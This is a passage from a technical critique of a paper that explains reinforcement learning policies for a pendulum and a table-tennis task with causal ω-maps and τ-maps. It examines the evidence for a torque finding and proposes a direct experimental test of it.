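$$\frac{q^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)},$$

where the variance is among episodes that share a sequence. If this variance is 1 for $P$ and 9 for $G$, including $G$ cuts the loss to a tenth, although the ω-map is no more accurate. This may be one reason why starting positions and incoming balls are so prominent in the published τ-maps.

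The best evidence that Policy A has a better side is therefore the direct comparison of returns, not the appearance of the starting position in the τ-map.

The ω-map doesn't have this ambiguity in these examples. In the chain, it gives equal weight to the shifts of $X_1$ and $X_2$ whether the high-level cause is $X_2$ or $X_3$. More generally, the predicted change in return, $\alpha\,\omega(i)$, has to match the average change that the sequence $i$ produces, which the experiment measures directly. The claim about Policy B's torque therefore has a firmer causal basis than the findings from the τ-map, even though it depends more on σ.

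### Approximate consistency on real tasks

Kekić and colleagues look for an approximate match between the detailed system and the simple model because, they write, perfect equality is "often infeasible". They don't claim that their maps for real tasks are exact. They leave extending the theoretical guarantees to more general systems for future work, and say that some applications may need to drop the assumption that the simple model is linear and Gaussian.

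An approximate explanation can still be useful if its errors are small. The July 2025 paper plots the consistency loss for artificial systems but doesn't give it for the pendulum or table tennis. It would be useful to compare the fitted model's loss with that of a model whose ω-map is constant, and which therefore predicts that perturbations have no effect. If the fitted model's loss were only slightly lower, its ω-map would explain little of what the perturbations do.

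Even a low loss at the chosen σ wouldn't show that the explanation holds for the unperturbed policy, because the loss is an average over the perturbations used.

### More negative torque for Policy B

The ω-map for Policy B predicts higher returns when the torque is more negative, "particularly towards the end of the episode". The perturbations stop after step 75 of the 200-step episode, so this must refer to the end of the perturbed period.

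Kekić and colleagues checked the finding by plotting the pendulum's average horizontal position over time. They report that the policy doesn't consistently keep the pendulum upright. It lets the pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then applies positive torque to carry it through a full rotation. They conclude that more negative torque at the top would prevent this.

The plot makes the conclusion plausible, because a torque that is consistently too positive could tip the pendulum in that direction. If the tipping happens well after step 75, the shifts are unlikely to be its immediate cause. But the plot only shows the failure. The evidence that a different torque would help comes from the perturbed episodes, in which the estimated σ was about 0.7 of the torque limit and random shifts affected every other torque in the first 75 steps. Without those shifts, the same change in torque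 could have a smaller or even opposite effect.

The ω-map also can't represent the conclusion's condition that the pendulum is at the top, because the map takes only the perturbations as input. It can estimate the average effect of a negative shift at step 70. Many pendulums may be near the top by then, but others may still be swinging up, and the shift may help some of those and hinder others.

The July 2025 version of the paper doesn't repeat the analysis of either task at another strength. It varies the strength only for artificial systems and when plotting degradation curves. The abstract by Kekić and colleagues for the April 2026 conference version doesn't mention such a comparison, and their slides show only one set of maps for each policy. These sources therefore provide no evidence that the torque finding holds at a lower σ.

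### Comparison with linear maps

Kekić and colleagues also fitted linear maps to both tasks. For Policy B, the linear ω-map again predicts that more negative torque would help, which suggests that the finding doesn't depend on the flexibility of the nonlinear map. But the paper describes only one set of perturbed episodes for each policy, so both maps probably come from the same data at the same σ. If so, their agreement doesn't show that the finding holds at other strengths.

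They also cite as support the linear τ-map for Policy B, which gives torque a strongly negative weight at the start of the episode and a fairly neutral one in the second half. They take this to suggest that episodes that begin with positive torque tend to end badly. However, the policy chooses its first torque partly according to where the pendulum starts, so the weight may reflect the starting position. The τ-map is therefore weaker evidence about torque than the ω-map, whose inputs the experimenter chose at random.

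For Policy A, the linear τ-map has mostly negative weights on angle and torque in the second half and an unstable pattern in the first half. Its weights on angular velocity are close to zero, except for an unexplained peak at the last step. Kekić and colleagues say that the negative weights correctly reflect the penalty for leaning away from upright and for large corrective torques. But a single weight on the angle can't represent a penalty for leaning in both directions.

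They also say that the linear map misses the difference between clockwise and counterclockwise episodes because it can represent only monotonic relationships, in which the return consistently rises or falls with a variable. This limit explains why the map can't describe the paths in detail, but not why it fails to show which starting side is better. Angles are positive on the left and negative on the right, so one negative weight on the starting angle could represent lower returns from the left. The unstable weights in the first half of the episode may have hidden this pattern.

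In table tennis, the linear τ-map has its largest weights just before and during contact with the ball. This is a sensible period, but the map gives little information about which positions are good or bad during it. The nonlinear map shows this in more detail and, for example, distinguishes swinging back from coming forward too early. These comparisons support using nonlinear maps, but they don't test the choice of σ.

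### Testing the torque claim directly

The most direct test would apply a negative shift to Policy B without the random perturbations and measure whether its return improves:

1. Run the policy without perturbations from a large set of starting positions and record the return over steps 76 to 200.
2. Run it again from the same positions with the same random numbers, adding a small constant negative shift at the steps where the ω-map predicts the most benefit.
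3. Repeat this with several sizes of shift, and with equal positive shifts for comparison.
4. Compare the average change in return with the model's prediction, $\alpha\,\omega(i)$.

If the chosen steps are 51 to 75, a shift of about −0.3 newton metres is a reasonable place to start. With a σ of 1.45, the sum of 25 independent shifts has a standard deviation of 7.25, and a constant shift of −0.29 at each step adds up to −7.25. The total push would therefore be within the range the original experiment covered, although a steady push may affect the pendulum differently from random shifts with the same total.

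Testing several sizes matters because a shift in the right direction can still be too large. Suppose a policy's torque near the top is $-8\theta + 0.5$, plus a damping term. Gravity acts there like a torque of about $5\theta$, so the pendulum settles where $-3\theta + 0.5 = 0$, about 9.5 degrees from upright. A constant shift of −0.5 would bring it upright. A shift of −1 would make it lean equally far the other way, so its return after settling would not improve.

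The test would need few episodes. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 20, an improvement of 1 would be four standard errors from zero with about 1,300 pairs. If the standard deviation is 63, the test would need about 12,700 pairs, which would take less than half a core-hour. These standard deviations come from Policy A, and Policy B may need more episodes if its occasional full rotations make its returns vary more.

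If a small negative shift raises the return and an equal positive one lowers it, the claim holds for the unperturbed policy, whatever σ the original experiment used. If the negative shift doesn't help, the analyst should repeat the test with the random perturbations switched on. If the shift helps only then, the ω-map describes the perturbed policy correctly but is a poor guide to the unperturbed one. If it helps in neither test, the map may fit the data poorly, or a constant shift may have a different effect from independent ones.

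Kekić and colleagues suggest applying the negative shift only when the pendulum is near the top. In a separate test, which would run until step 200, the analyst could add the shift whenever the pendulum is within 24 degrees of upright, where the motor is strong enough to hold it against gravity. Counting how often the pendulum tips over would show whether the shift prevents the failure they describe. Success would support their remedy but wouldn't validate the ω-map, which covers only the first 75 steps and doesn't depend on the pendulum's position.
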